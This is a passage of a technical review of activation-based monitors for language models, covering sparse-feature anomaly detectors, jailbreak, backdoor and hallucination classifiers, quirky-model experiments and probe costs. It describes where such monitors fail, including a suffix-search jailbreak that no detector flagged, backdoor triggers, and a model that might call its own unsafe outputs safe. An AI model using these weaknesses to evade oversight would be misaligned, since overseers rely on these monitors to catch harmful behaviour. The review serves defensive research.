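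Within a cluster, safe and unsafe answers activate nearly the same features. For each cluster, Chen and colleagues listed the features inside the mask that were active on more than half of the safe answers, and made the same list for the unsafe answers. In the typical cluster, at least 94 per cent of the features that appeared on either list appeared on both. The detector therefore responds mainly to how strongly features are active, and a monitor that only counted active features would miss most of the difference. The comparison excludes features outside the mask, so rarer features may still distinguish the two groups.

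### Harmless inputs of a new kind

The main test drew its safe inputs from the same sources as the reference set. A second test added two harmless datasets that the detectors had never seen: HellaSwag, where the task is to predict how an everyday description continues, and a collection of ordinary requests for help. In this test, a detector had to score unsafe answers above harmless ones from both the familiar and the new sources. The table gives the results for the simpler detector, with a threshold that flags 5 per cent of safe inputs from the familiar sources.

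| Model | AUROC | New harmless inputs flagged | AUROC after calibration | Flagged after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.27 | 92% | 0.99 | 0.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.52 | 73% | 0.97 | 1.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.71 | 16% | 0.98 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.39 | 83% | 0.99 | 0.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.75 | 12% | 0.97 | 4.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.45 | 62% | 0.96 | 2.6% |

Before calibration, the detector flagged most of the new harmless inputs on four of the six models. On three models its AUROC was below 0.5, meaning that it usually scored a random unsafe answer as more normal than a random harmless one. The learned detector, which had the higher average AUROC in the main test, was below 0.5 on all six. Such a detector could do more harm than good in a service that receives a new kind of harmless request.

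Calibration uses a small labelled sample to rescale the anomaly score s separately in each cluster:

g = a_c · s + b_c

Logistic regression fits a_c and b_c so that a high g indicates an unsafe input. For clusters with few labelled examples, a_c and b_c stay close to the values fitted on all clusters together. Using separate values for each cluster can change the ranking, and so the AUROC, by raising or lowering all of a cluster's scores relative to the others, whereas rescaling every score in the same way would leave the ranking unchanged. A negative a_c reverses the score in clusters where unsafe answers lie closer to the centre than safe ones.

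With 1 per cent of the unsafe data (about 3,100 examples) and 1 per cent of the new harmless data (about 540), the AUROC rose to between 0.96 and 0.99, similar to the supervised probe's 0.95 to 0.98. With only about ten unsafe examples, the simpler detector reached 0.73 to 0.89.

The published detection rates for this test are harder to interpret. On Ministral, the uncalibrated detector caught 68 per cent of unsafe inputs in the main test but only 5 per cent in this one, although the paper describes the same kind of threshold for both. A threshold set on all the harmless inputs, including the new ones, would explain the lower rate.

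### Whether the calibrated detector is still unsupervised

*Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen et al., 2019) calls methods semi-supervised if they add a few labelled anomalies to mostly normal data. The calibrated detector is semi-supervised in this sense because its decisions depend on labels, even though its clusters and features come from safe examples alone.

Much of the method's accuracy may come from those labels. Half of the unsafe answers fall in two to nine clusters and half of the new harmless ones in one to three, and no cluster is in both groups. Chen and colleagues give a formula for how accurately one could classify inputs from the cluster alone. From their published distributions, a rough estimate is that the best such rule would classify 81 to 87 per cent of inputs correctly on five of the models, given equal numbers of unsafe and familiar safe inputs.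 The offsets b_c can implement a rule of this kind, which amounts to a coarse supervised classifier.

This matters because anomalies need not resemble one another, as Ruff and colleagues point out. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021) found that training on labelled anomalies similar to normal data can greatly worsen the detection of different, unseen ones. Calibration may do less damage because it leaves the features and clusters unchanged. But if it lowers the scores in a cluster full of new harmless requests, a new attack that falls in the same cluster becomes harder to catch. We can't tell from the experiments how often this would happen, because the calibration sample came from the same two harmless datasets and three unsafe categories as the test data.

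Even without calibration, the detector can miss a new attack completely. Chen and colleagues tried a jailbreak that searches for text to append to a harmful request until the model stops refusing. It succeeded on 49 of 50 requests with Llama and 47 of 50 with Qwen2 1.5B, and the simpler detector flagged none of them. At its average detection rate in the main test, the detector would have caught about 23 of the 50 on Llama. The attack never used the anomaly score, so it adapted to the model's refusals and not to the detector. Chen and colleagues nevertheless respond that they claim to detect only attacks that do not adapt to the detector. They do not recommend replacing supervised detectors with unsupervised ones.

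### What the theorem proves

Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about how many safe examples the simpler detector needs. It compares the fitted detector with an ideal one built from unlimited safe data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new safe inputs on which the two disagree is at most

η + L · [ρ + √(2s/(nπ)) · (v + B√(2 ln(4K/δ)))]

Here n is the number of safe examples, K the number of clusters and π the share of examples in the smallest one. The largest number of kept features that vary within any cluster is s, and v and B limit how widely they vary. L measures how many safe inputs score near the threshold. The clustering errors are η, the share of safe inputs assigned to a different cluster, and ρ, the resulting error in the centres.

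The total number of features, N, does not appear in this bound. It enters only through the number of examples needed to find the right mask:

n ≥ (8/γ²) · ln(4N/δ)

where γ is the gap in frequency between the last feature kept and the first one left out. As in compressed sensing, the dependence on N is logarithmic, so doubling N hardly raises the requirement.

The condition on the gap γ is harder to meet. With 165,000 examples and δ = 0.05, γ must be at least 2.6 percentage points. On Llama, the 400th most frequent feature can be active on at most about 17 per cent of inputs, so a drop of 2.6 points to the 401st seems unlikely. The proof requires exactly the right mask, although in practice confusing two features of nearly equal frequency should do little harm.

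The theorem does not show that the clustering errors are small. It also assumes that the SAE is fixed in advance or trained on separate data, whereas in the experiments it was trained on the same pool of safe examples. Most importantly, the theorem covers only how accurately the detector learns what is normal. Local sparsity implies nothing about whether unsafe answers fall outside the normal range.

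### Following features across layers

In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) use sparse features for a different task, detecting requests outside the subject a service is meant to handle. They train only on in-domain text. At each layer of two Gemma 2 models, they average the SAE features over the tokens, discard features that are common in all kinds of text, and record which ten of the rest are strongest. They then count how often feature i at one layer occurs with feature j at the next, and use these counts to estimate the probability p(j | i). The anomaly score of a new text is the average of −log p(j | i) over all such pairs, so unfamiliar sequences of features score high.

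This method records which features are strongest but not how strong they are. Within a cluster, however, safe and unsafe answers differed mostly in how strongly the features were active. The two approaches may therefore suit different anomalies. A change of subject brings in different features, while a harmful answer on a familiar subject may only change how strongly the usual features are active.

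When the reference set was newsgroup posts and the anomalies were film reviews or other unrelated text, the AUROC on Gemma 2 2B ranged from 0.92 to 0.99. A baseline that compares the original model's probabilities with those of a copy fine-tuned on the domain did better, scoring at least 0.99 in every case. The datasets differ in length and format as well as subject, so this is an easy test.

A harder test used news articles from a single collection. With one of four topics as the reference set, the SAE method scored 0.88 to 0.98 and the baseline scored 0.73 to 0.82. Some of the SAE method's errors were reasonable, such as accepting reports of technology companies' earnings as business news. The method did worst on a set of requests with 150 narrowly defined purposes, scoring 0.74 against the baseline's 0.87. Shaheen and Mendelson suggest that SAE features are too coarse to separate such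 fine categories. On the larger Gemma 2 9B, the method improved to 0.84 on these requests but did worse on the news articles.

They also tried the strongest 32 coordinates of the raw activation vector instead of SAE features. With another scoring method, the average AUROC on the news articles was 0.75, compared with 0.91 for the strongest 32 SAE features. Massive activations may partly explain the difference, since a few coordinates that are large in nearly every text would take up places among the 32 without indicating what a text is about.

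## What such detectors have caught and missed

Researchers have used activations to look for jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its safety training), false answers and backdoors. Their detectors use counts of active neurons, trends in uncertainty, vector lengths and distances from a reference set. None of these studies tests a sparsity ratio alone as an alarm, so they provide only indirect evidence about how well one would work.

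### Active neurons during jailbreaks

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, trained classifiers to recognise abnormal behaviour from a model's activations, a method they call Hidden State Forensics. For each prompt, they took the vectors from the attention and MLP layers at the final input token, whose coordinates they call neurons. The full version of the detector uses the value of every coordinate, which captures how intense the activity is. The light version captures only how widespread the activity is, by counting the coordinates in each layer that exceed a fixed threshold. Both versions keep only the layers where normal and abnormal prompts differ most on average. A small neural network trained on labelled normal and abnormal examples then classifies the prompt.

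The headline average accuracies are 97 per cent on jailbreaks, 92 per cent on backdoors and 83 per cent on hallucinations. The jailbreak and backdoor figures match the averages of the light version below, so they come from counting and not from the richer detector.

| Model | Jailbreaks, light | Jailbreaks, full | Backdoors, light | Backdoors, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 98.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
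| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.3% | 99.7% | 87.7% | 99.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.3% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 97.2% | 99.0% | 80.6% | 100% |
| Average | 97.4% | 99.5% | 92.0% | 99.8% |

The light version comes closer to a sparsity monitor than anything else tested on these targets. On Llama 2 7B it reduces each prompt to 32 counts, half from attention layers and half from MLP layers. Average accuracy on jailbreaks fell from 98.9 to 84.5 per cent with eight counts instead of 32, so a single count would not have been enough. The full version did as well with eight layers as with 16. The classifier also needs labels to learn which pattern of counts indicates an attack. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the same counts could support an unsupervised detector, but they tested only supervised ones.

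These counts use a fixed threshold, so they depend on the scale of the activations, and the effect can be large. For a vector of 4,096 Gaussian coordinates and a threshold of twice their standard deviation, making the vector 20 per cent longer raises the count from about 93 to about 196. Zhou and colleagues had to set different thresholds for different models, from 0.2 for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B down to 0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B.

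In Llama 2 7B, most layers had about as many active neurons for 100 attack prompts as for 100 normal ones, but in a few layers the number rose sharply under attack. Jin and colleagues, who examined different vectors, found sparser ones on harder problems. A single vector could gain active neurons and also become sparser. For example, if (0.15, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) becomes (0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) and coordinates above 0.2 count as active, the number of active coordinates rises from none to four, while the largest coordinate's share of the energy rises from 43 to 75 per cent. A detector therefore can't assume that danger always moves activations in one direction.

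The high accuracy is hard to interpret because all the normal prompts came from one collection of ordinary instructions and questions, while many of the attacks used elaborate templates or added strings of text. A classifier could separate the two groups by length or format alone. One family of attacks used a single complicated template, and the light version caught every example of it on all four models. Testing the classifier on harmless requests in the same template would show whether it had learned anything besides the template.

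Zhou and colleagues also tested their jailbreak classifiers on two collections of attacks that they had not used in training. The light version detected 91.5 to 100 per cent of one collection, depending on the model, and 71 to 96.5 per cent of the other. The full version detected at least 91 per cent of both. They report no new harmless prompts in this test, so a classifier that flagged everything unlike its training instructions would have done just as well. The unsupervised detectors of Chen and colleagues often wrongly flagged prompts for being unlike their training instructions.

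The method needs little extra computation. Using a quarter of the layers, it added 5 to 6 per cent to the processing time of the smaller models and just over 1 per cent to that of Llama 3.1 70B. Activation-based detectors can fail against inputs designed to defeat them, but Zhou and colleagues did not test any.

### Uncertainty and vector length across a prompt

In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful prompts without training a classifier. At each layer, they took the activation vector for every token of the prompt and applied the step that normally converts the last hidden state into next-token probabilities. They then computed the entropy of these probabilities, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The main scores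 describe the trend in each layer's entropy along the prompt.

Suppose the entropies are 5, 4, 4.5 and 3. Monotonicity is the share of steps that go in a chosen direction. Two of the three steps go down, so downward monotonicity is 0.67. Kendall's τ compares every pair of positions, not just neighbouring ones. Five of the six pairs fall and one rises, so τ is (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67. Neither score depends on the overall level of entropy.

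This method still uses labels. Entropy tended to fall along harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen but to rise in Gemma, and Nikolenko and colleagues used held-out data to set the direction for each model. They also chose to report results from a layer about 69 per cent of the way through each model because it did best on average. The table gives average AUROCs over six pairings of harmful and harmless datasets.

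| Score and layer | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity, 69% depth | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Kendall's τ, 69% depth | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Mean entropy, 69% depth | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Monotonicity, last layer | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Mean entropy, last layer | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that trends over the prompt separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, while averages carry little information. Their results support this in the middle of Llama and Gemma but not at the last layer, where mean entropy beat monotonicity, a measure of trend, on Llama and nearly equalled it on Qwen. The last-layer figures come from an appendix that may inflate weak scores. It gives 0.66 for Gemma's monotonicity, compared with 0.57 in the main results, apparently because it scores each comparison in whichever direction gives the higher result.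 Mean entropy at the last layer is still worth testing as an alternative, because a monitor can compute it from the model's output probabilities without reading activations.

The trend scores failed on a harder set of harmless prompts, which resemble harmful requests in subject and phrasing. Monotonicity had an AUROC of 0.35 on both Llama and Qwen and 0.44 on Gemma, so harmless prompts usually scored as more suspicious than harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the two groups, but similarity alone should bring the AUROC towards 0.5, not well below it. Some of the supposedly harmless prompts are borderline, such as a request for an email that asks a user for login credentials.

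Prompt length could explain part of both results. Suppose entropy falls over the first five steps of any prompt, as the context builds up, and then rises or falls at random. Downward monotonicity would then be about 0.75 for a prompt with ten steps but about 0.53 for one with a hundred. If the harmful prompts were mostly short and the routine harmless ones long, length alone would separate them, and short harmless prompts would look suspicious.

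One result in the appendix supports this suspicion. On Llama, using the highest first-layer entropy in the prompt as the score gave an average AUROC of 0.93, almost as good as monotonicity. This score probably depends on length, because longer prompts contain more entropy values and so tend to have a higher maximum. Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge that length affects entropy and list a comparison with length as future work.

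The results also provide little evidence about successful jailbreaks, because the study did not check whether the models complied with the dangerous requests in the harmful datasets. Llama and Gemma were base models, which lack the safety training that a jailbreak is meant to defeat.

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, measured the Euclidean length of the activation vector at every layer and token position, and compared the average lengths for jailbreak and harmless prompts. The averages were broadly similar, especially in the Llama and Mistral models, but differed consistently at particular layers and positions. They report no detection score for length alone. A scale-free statistic would differ between the two kinds of prompt only if the relative sizes of the vectors' entries differed, not just their lengths.

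Prompt length could also explain where the differences appear. Researchers usually pad prompts to a common length before averaging them by position, as Kadali and Papalexakis did. If the jailbreaks were longer than the harmless prompts, the averages at later positions could differ because more of the harmless prompts had ended.

Kadali and Papalexakis trained a supervised classifier to detect jailbreaks from a model's activations. At each layer, they arranged the activations in a three-dimensional table of prompts, token positions and coordinates, and approximated it as a sum of 20 simple patterns. This gave each prompt 20 numbers that measure how strongly it contains each pattern. Using these numbers, the classifier separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts well in eight models, including base models without safety training and Mamba, which is not a transformer. The separation was already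 present in the early layers. Kadali and Papalexakis take this as a sign that models encode hostile intent soon after reading the prompt, but it could also reflect a difference in wording, because their jailbreaks were mainly role-play and instructions to ignore the rules, which have a recognisable style.

The researchers also used the classifier to disrupt attacks on a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose refusal training had been disabled. The model skipped any layer that the classifier rated as strongly affected by a jailbreak. Of 100 jailbreaks, 78 did not produce a harmful answer, and 94 of 100 harmless prompts received a normal one. The 78 include incoherent or cut-off answers, and the researchers did not report how often the attacks succeeded without the intervention, so some of the 78 might have failed anyway.

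### False answers supplied to the model

Zhou and colleagues tested their classifiers on hallucinations by adding a correct or a false answer to each question and recording the activations at the end. The full version averaged 88 to 92 per cent accuracy, depending on the model, and the light version averaged 83 per cent overall.

Accuracy depended heavily on the questions. On Llama 2 7B, the light version was 99.5 per cent accurate on one dataset that supplies background facts with each question. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions without supplying such facts, it was 51 per cent accurate, about the same as guessing. Even the full version averaged only 68 per cent on TruthfulQA. A false answer is much easier to detect when it contradicts facts in the prompt. The models were also processing answers written by others, and their activations may differ when they produce false statements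 themselves.

### Quirky models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built the "quirky" models described earlier to study false answers that a model produces itself. These models apply a faulty rule for Bob names but not for Alice names. In the addition task, for example, the rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so a model following it rejects 23 + 45 = 68 and accepts 23 + 45 = 78. When the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, the rule checks only for negation words such as "not" or "never".

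*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* reported an average AUROC of 0.95 for detecting the faulty answers. The researchers trained a probe at each layer to predict the correct answer to easy Alice questions. For each question, they combined the outputs of all the probes into one vector and measured its Mahalanobis distance from the vectors for the easy Alice questions. The method used labels for right and wrong answers but no examples of Bob's behaviour. This result is for the easier version of the task, with a single Alice and a single Bob.

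In a first progress report, EleutherAI tested the version with many names on Mistral 7B, using a range of unsupervised detectors. The best detector that scored each input separately was the Mahalanobis distance of the activations, with an average AUROC of 0.87. Johnston and colleagues (2025) list 0.82 for what appears to be the same detector and do not explain the difference.

Scoring a batch of new inputs together raised the average to 0.94. This method, called quantum entropy, first rescales the activations so that the trusted examples vary equally in all directions. It then finds directions in which the new batch varies more, and gives higher scores to inputs that lie far along them. The method works best when many inputs share the same anomaly, as all the Bob questions in a task do.

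The gain would shrink if anomalies were rare. Suppose that Bob questions lie five standard deviations from Alice questions in one direction. If they make up half of the batch, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to 7.25, which is easy to notice. If they make up one in 10,000, it rises only to 1.0025. Johnston and colleagues point out that the method they adapted was designed for settings where anomalies are rare and no trusted data is available, but in their own tests anomalies were common and trusted data was available.

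### The failure on Llama 3.1

EleutherAI had set aside Llama 3.1 8B to check whether the detectors would work on a second model. In its second update, EleutherAI reported that the detectors worked about as well as before on arithmetic but poorly on everything else. The table gives the average AUROC over all the detectors Johnston and colleagues tried, and shows which models had learned the faulty rule.

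| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Learned the faulty rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 | Both |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 | Both |
| Contradiction | 0.74 | 0.53 | Mistral only |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | Mistral only |
| Hemispheres | 0.80 | 0.52 | Mistral only |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 | Both |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 | Both |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 | Both |
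| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 | Llama only |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 | Both |

The failure is narrower than the overall averages suggest. On three of the five non-arithmetic tasks, Llama had not learned to behave differently for Bob, so the detectors had no anomaly to find. On the six tasks where both models had learned the faulty rule, the detectors averaged 0.84 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama, and the whole difference comes from the questions about city populations. The detectors did badly on sentiment in both models.

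The population result is still a serious failure, because the average detector did no better than guessing even though Llama clearly gave different answers for Alice and Bob. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

The detectors made the opposite error on modular addition. Mistral had not learned the faulty rule for this task, yet the detectors distinguished Bob questions from Alice questions, so they must have responded to the names or to some other effect of them.

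EleutherAI found that the detectors' success depended on how far apart the two groups of activations were. It measured this separation as

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / total variance

where μ_A and μ_B are the mean activation vectors for Alice and Bob questions. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. A simple calculation gives similar limits. If a vector has 4,096 independent coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, an S of 0.01 means a squared distance of 41 between the means. The squared distance of normal vectors from their own mean already varies by about 90, so the AUROC would be only 0.62. With an S of 0.1 it would exceed 0.99.

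An operator can't calculate S without labelled anomalies. EleutherAI looked for a substitute in the model's outputs, such as how much they vary from question to question, but this explained only 21 per cent of the differences in separation. A monitor's success on one behaviour is therefore weak evidence that it will detect another.

### Different scores, similar results

Richer descriptions of the activations did not make the detectors reliable. Johnston and colleagues' count of newly active SAE features is the closest thing in these experiments to an unsupervised sparsity count, though it leaves out the familiar features. On Llama, its average AUROC was 0.74, the same as the Mahalanobis distance of the raw activations. It was almost perfect on addition but no better than guessing on hemispheres.

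The two scores also did well and badly on the same tasks and layers, with a correlation of 0.99 between their AUROCs. EleutherAI found the same similarity when it used a normalising flow, a network that transforms the activations into a simpler distribution, before calculating the Mahalanobis distance. This suggests that the detectors were limited by how much the activations differed rather than by the choice of formula. A sparsity ratio is unlikely to do better, because it discards most of the information that these detectors used.

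A greater difference appeared when detectors measured effects instead of activations. Attribution patching estimates how much the model's answer would change if one attention head produced its average output instead of its actual one. A detector can compare these estimated effects with those on trusted questions. These detectors' results had a correlation of only 0.60 with those of the Mahalanobis distance. They were worse overall but sometimes did better than guessing where activation distances failed. In EleutherAI's first report, for example, they did notably better on the contradiction task. Combining effects with activations did not improve average performance.

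*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* also examines whether trusted examples can account for the output, rather than where an activation lies. This is closer to the original aim of mechanistic anomaly detection, but it requires much more than computing one statistic from h.

Johnston and colleagues also trained a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from true statements, but it did not detect Bob's answers in Mistral well either. Its average AUROC was 0.64, and on addition it did slightly worse than chance. The model evidently represents a faulty arithmetic rule differently from a popular misconception, even though both lead to false answers.

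### Backdoors

Zhou and colleagues implanted backdoors in four models using two triggers. One was the invented word "BadMagic" at a random place in the prompt, and the other was the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" at the start. Their full classifier was at least 99 per cent accurate on every model. The light version was almost as accurate on two models, but only 88 per cent accurate on Llama 3.1 8B and 81 per cent on Gemma 7B.

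The classifiers were trained on 800 poisoned and 800 clean prompts, the same ones used to implant the backdoors. A defender who already had these prompts could simply search for the trigger. Every poisoned prompt contains the trigger and no clean one does, so a classifier could reach high accuracy by detecting the trigger's words rather than the backdoor's effect on the model.

Running the same prompts through a copy of the model without the backdoor would help separate these explanations. If a classifier trained on the clean copy's activations were equally accurate, the backdoor would not explain the accuracy. An alarm could also use a trusted copy as a reference. The trigger words affect both models' activations, but the backdoor affects only one model's, so the difference between them should be a better anomaly score than either model's activations alone. Fine-tuning also changes activations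 on ordinary prompts, so the alarm would still need a baseline for the difference on those prompts.

Distance-based detectors do not need poisoned examples. The detector of Min and colleagues also needs only clean examples. Johnston and colleagues took their Mahalanobis detector from earlier work on image classifiers with poisoned training data. They see the main difference between backdoor detection and anomaly detection as being that backdoor detection usually assumes the cause is a rare word or pattern in the input, while anomaly detection assumes nothing about the cause.

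ONION, an older defence, removes words that make a prompt less predictable, so it works best when triggers are rare words. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, its strictest setting removed 98 per cent of the "BadMagic" triggers but only 76 per cent of the "Discussing OpenAI" ones, whose words are common. It also removed, on average, 22 per cent of the words in the prompts. An activation monitor leaves the prompt intact, which is an advantage even if it is no more accurate.

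### Glitch tokens

A glitch token is a vocabulary item that rarely or never appeared in the model's training data, usually because the vocabulary was compiled from different text. Some known examples are Reddit usernames. A model may be unable to repeat such a token and may produce unrelated text instead.

Training has hardly adjusted an under-trained token's initial vector to represent a meaning, so the vector may have an unusual length or lie close to those of other unused tokens. An engineer can therefore compare all the token vectors in advance and then ask the model to repeat the suspicious tokens. This is easier than monitoring prompts because the vocabulary is finite, each token needs only one check, and a false alarm adds only one question to the model.

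A sparsity ratio could plausibly identify tokens that were unused in training. Training often starts from vectors of independent Gaussian values, so an unused token's vector would have an effective count near 0.64d and a Hoyer sparsity near 0.20. Weight decay might have shrunk the vector, but this would not change either value. The ratio would work only if the vectors of ordinary tokens were clearly more concentrated, which an engineer could check in one pass over the vocabulary.

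## Comparison with trained probes and output monitors

An operator considering a sparsity ratio can usually use a trained probe or an output monitor instead. All three can raise an alarm about equally quickly, but they differ greatly in the labels and computation they need and in what the operator can learn from an alarm.

### The cost of computing each monitor

The sparsity ratio takes about four operations per coordinate: taking the absolute value, adding it to one total, squaring the coordinate and adding the square to another total. A linear probe takes two, multiplying each coordinate by a learned weight and adding the product to a total. The model performs about two operations per parameter for every token, or 16 billion if it has 8 billion parameters. With 4,096 coordinates and 32 layers, the operation counts compare as follows.

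| Monitor | Operations per token | Share of the model's own work |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 8,000 | 0.00005% |
| Sparsity ratio, one layer | 16,000 | 0.0001% |
| Linear probe, all layers | 262,000 | 0.002% |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 34 million | 0.2% |
| SAE with 16,384 features, one layer | 134 million | 0.8% |
| Text classifier with 1 billion parameters | 2 billion | 12.5% |
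| Text monitor as large as the model | 16 billion | 100% |

The ratio thus takes no less computation than a probe, and both take very little. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, estimates that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B takes 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. The probe estimate assumes 46 layers of 4,096 coordinates, but Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers of 5,376. Correcting this raises the estimate to about 667,000 operations, which is still far below 8 billion.

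Software that monitors activations has to copy them out of the running model, which adds overhead beyond the arithmetic. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), which compares several detectors, leaves this overhead out of its estimates. Zhou and colleagues' classifier, described earlier, added 5 to 6 per cent to the processing time of smaller models although it did little arithmetic. A ratio and a probe need the same vector, so the copying overhead is the same for both. An output monitor needs no activations, so it is the only one of the three that works for people who use a model through an interface that returns only text.

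The ratio needs only a reference set of normal inputs, while a probe also needs labelled examples of the behaviour it should catch.

### How many labels a probe needs

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used one of the largest probe datasets, a collection of 163,016 labelled transcripts, to train probes to detect statements that a model has reason to believe are false. Performance on a separate test was still improving at the full training set size. If every probe needed that much data, there would be a strong case for label-free statistics.

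Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied the opposite situation, with plentiful normal examples but only one to ten verified bad ones. They trained 13 kinds of probe to recognise either spam emails or dishonest answers that a model gives under pressure. For the five best kinds, training on all the normal examples (1,750 emails or 340 answers) raised the average AUROC by about 0.05 compared with training on equal numbers of good and bad examples. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the probes caught 9 percentage points more of the spam and 3 points more of the dishonest answers. With 50 to 150 bad examples, the extra normal ones made little difference to the AUROC.

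Adding variations of the bad emails written by another language model also helped. Doubling the number of bad emails this way improved the probes about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but multiplying it by ten or twenty made the probes worse, apparently because they learned the writing model's style.

A simple calculation shows why so few examples can be useful. Suppose that normal vectors have 4,096 independent coordinates with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that an attack shifts their mean by a distance Δ in some direction. The simplest probe uses the average of m known attack vectors as its weights. That average is the true shift plus noise of length about √(4,096/m), so the probe's AUROC on further attacks of the same kind is about

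Φ(Δ² / √(2(Δ² + 4,096/m)))

| Monitor | AUROC, Δ = 5 | AUROC, Δ = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity ratio, shift spread evenly over the coordinates | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Sparsity ratio, shift in a single coordinate | 0.62 | over 0.99 |
| Distance from the normal mean | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Probe with 1 example | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Probe with 10 examples | 0.80 | over 0.99 |
| Probe with 100 examples | 0.99 | over 0.99 |
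| Probe trained on an attack in an unrelated direction | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A single example is enough for the probe to do slightly better than the distance, because it gives the probe the rough direction of the shift. The ratio depends entirely on how the shift aligns with the coordinate axes. Real activations are correlated and attacks vary, so the actual values will differ, but the ordering is a reasonable guide.

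Few-example probes therefore remove much of the reason to use label-free statistics once somebody has caught the behaviour. A ratio already needs normal examples for its reference set, and Tyagi and Heimersheim used the same kind of examples to improve their probes, so adding a few bad examples takes little more work. The distance can still detect an attack unlike any known one if the attack moves the activations far enough, whereas a probe trained on something else may miss it.

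Tyagi and Heimersheim's evidence is also limited because spam is an easy concept for a language model and they tested only on examples where the model itself knew the right answer. When they applied the email probes to spam text messages, the extra normal examples slightly lowered the detection rate at a 1 per cent false alarm rate. A handful of examples may define one kind of dishonesty well but barely define another.

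### Asking the model a question first

*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) compared several probes on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tasks were to recognise harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and positive or negative film reviews. An ordinary probe used the activation vector at the end of the passage. A prompted probe used the vector at the end of a question appended to the passage, such as "Does the passage contain violence?" An SAE probe was a classifier fitted to the highest value that each feature reached anywhere in the passage, using only the 1,000 features that differed most between the two classes.

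The prompted probe was generally the best when labels were few, but the SAE probe was about as good when there were many. The prompted probe also generalized better when Tillman and Mossing trained it on English passages and tested it on other languages, whereas the SAE probe lost more of its accuracy than an ordinary probe. Combining prompts with SAE features did not substantially improve performance further.

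Two other methods that were tested need hardly any labels. One asks the model whether the passage contains violence and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The other, Linear Artificial Tomography, appends the same question to each passage, subtracts the activation vectors of pairs of passages, and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. A passage's score is its position along that direction. Linear Artificial Tomography never did better than asking the model directly, and it needed labels to determine which end of the direction meant "violent". Any one-sided threshold on a sparsity ratio has the same problem.

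Asking the model a question in plain language is an alternative to label-free statistics that also needs no labels, and it can take little extra computation. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes monitors that append a question to a temporary copy of the model's stored intermediate results, take one measurement and discard the copy, so the model does not process the conversation again. For a 1,000-token conversation, a 30-token question adds about 3 per cent to the computation needed to process the conversation.

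Tillman and Mossing point out that a model asked about its own outputs might learn to protect itself by calling unsafe ones safe, and that the monitoring question could act as the cue. A probe or a ratio computed during ordinary operation gives the model no such cue. They say their results on factual errors suggest that such self-protection is not yet a problem. They also report that, in their experience, a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation did as well as their best probes on harassment and violence.

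### Probes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's first published work on cheap monitors, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, aimed to replace a separate text classifier, which can add about a quarter to the cost of running a model. The team trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The better probes matched a separate classifier that cost about 2 per cent as much to run as the main model. Retraining only the main model's last layer as a classifier did better still, slightly outperforming a separate classifier that cost 25 per cent as much.

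How the probe combined its scores over tokens mattered greatly. A probe applied to the average of all the token vectors did worse than the smallest classifier they tried. A moving average solved most of the problem:

EMA_t = 0.5 · s_t + 0.5 · EMA_(t−1)

Here s_t is the probe's score at token t, and the prompt's score is the highest value of the moving average. Suppose that ten consecutive tokens in a prompt of 1,000 score 0.9 and the rest score 0. The plain average is 0.009, but the moving average reaches 0.9. If only one token scored 0.9, the moving average would reach only 0.45.

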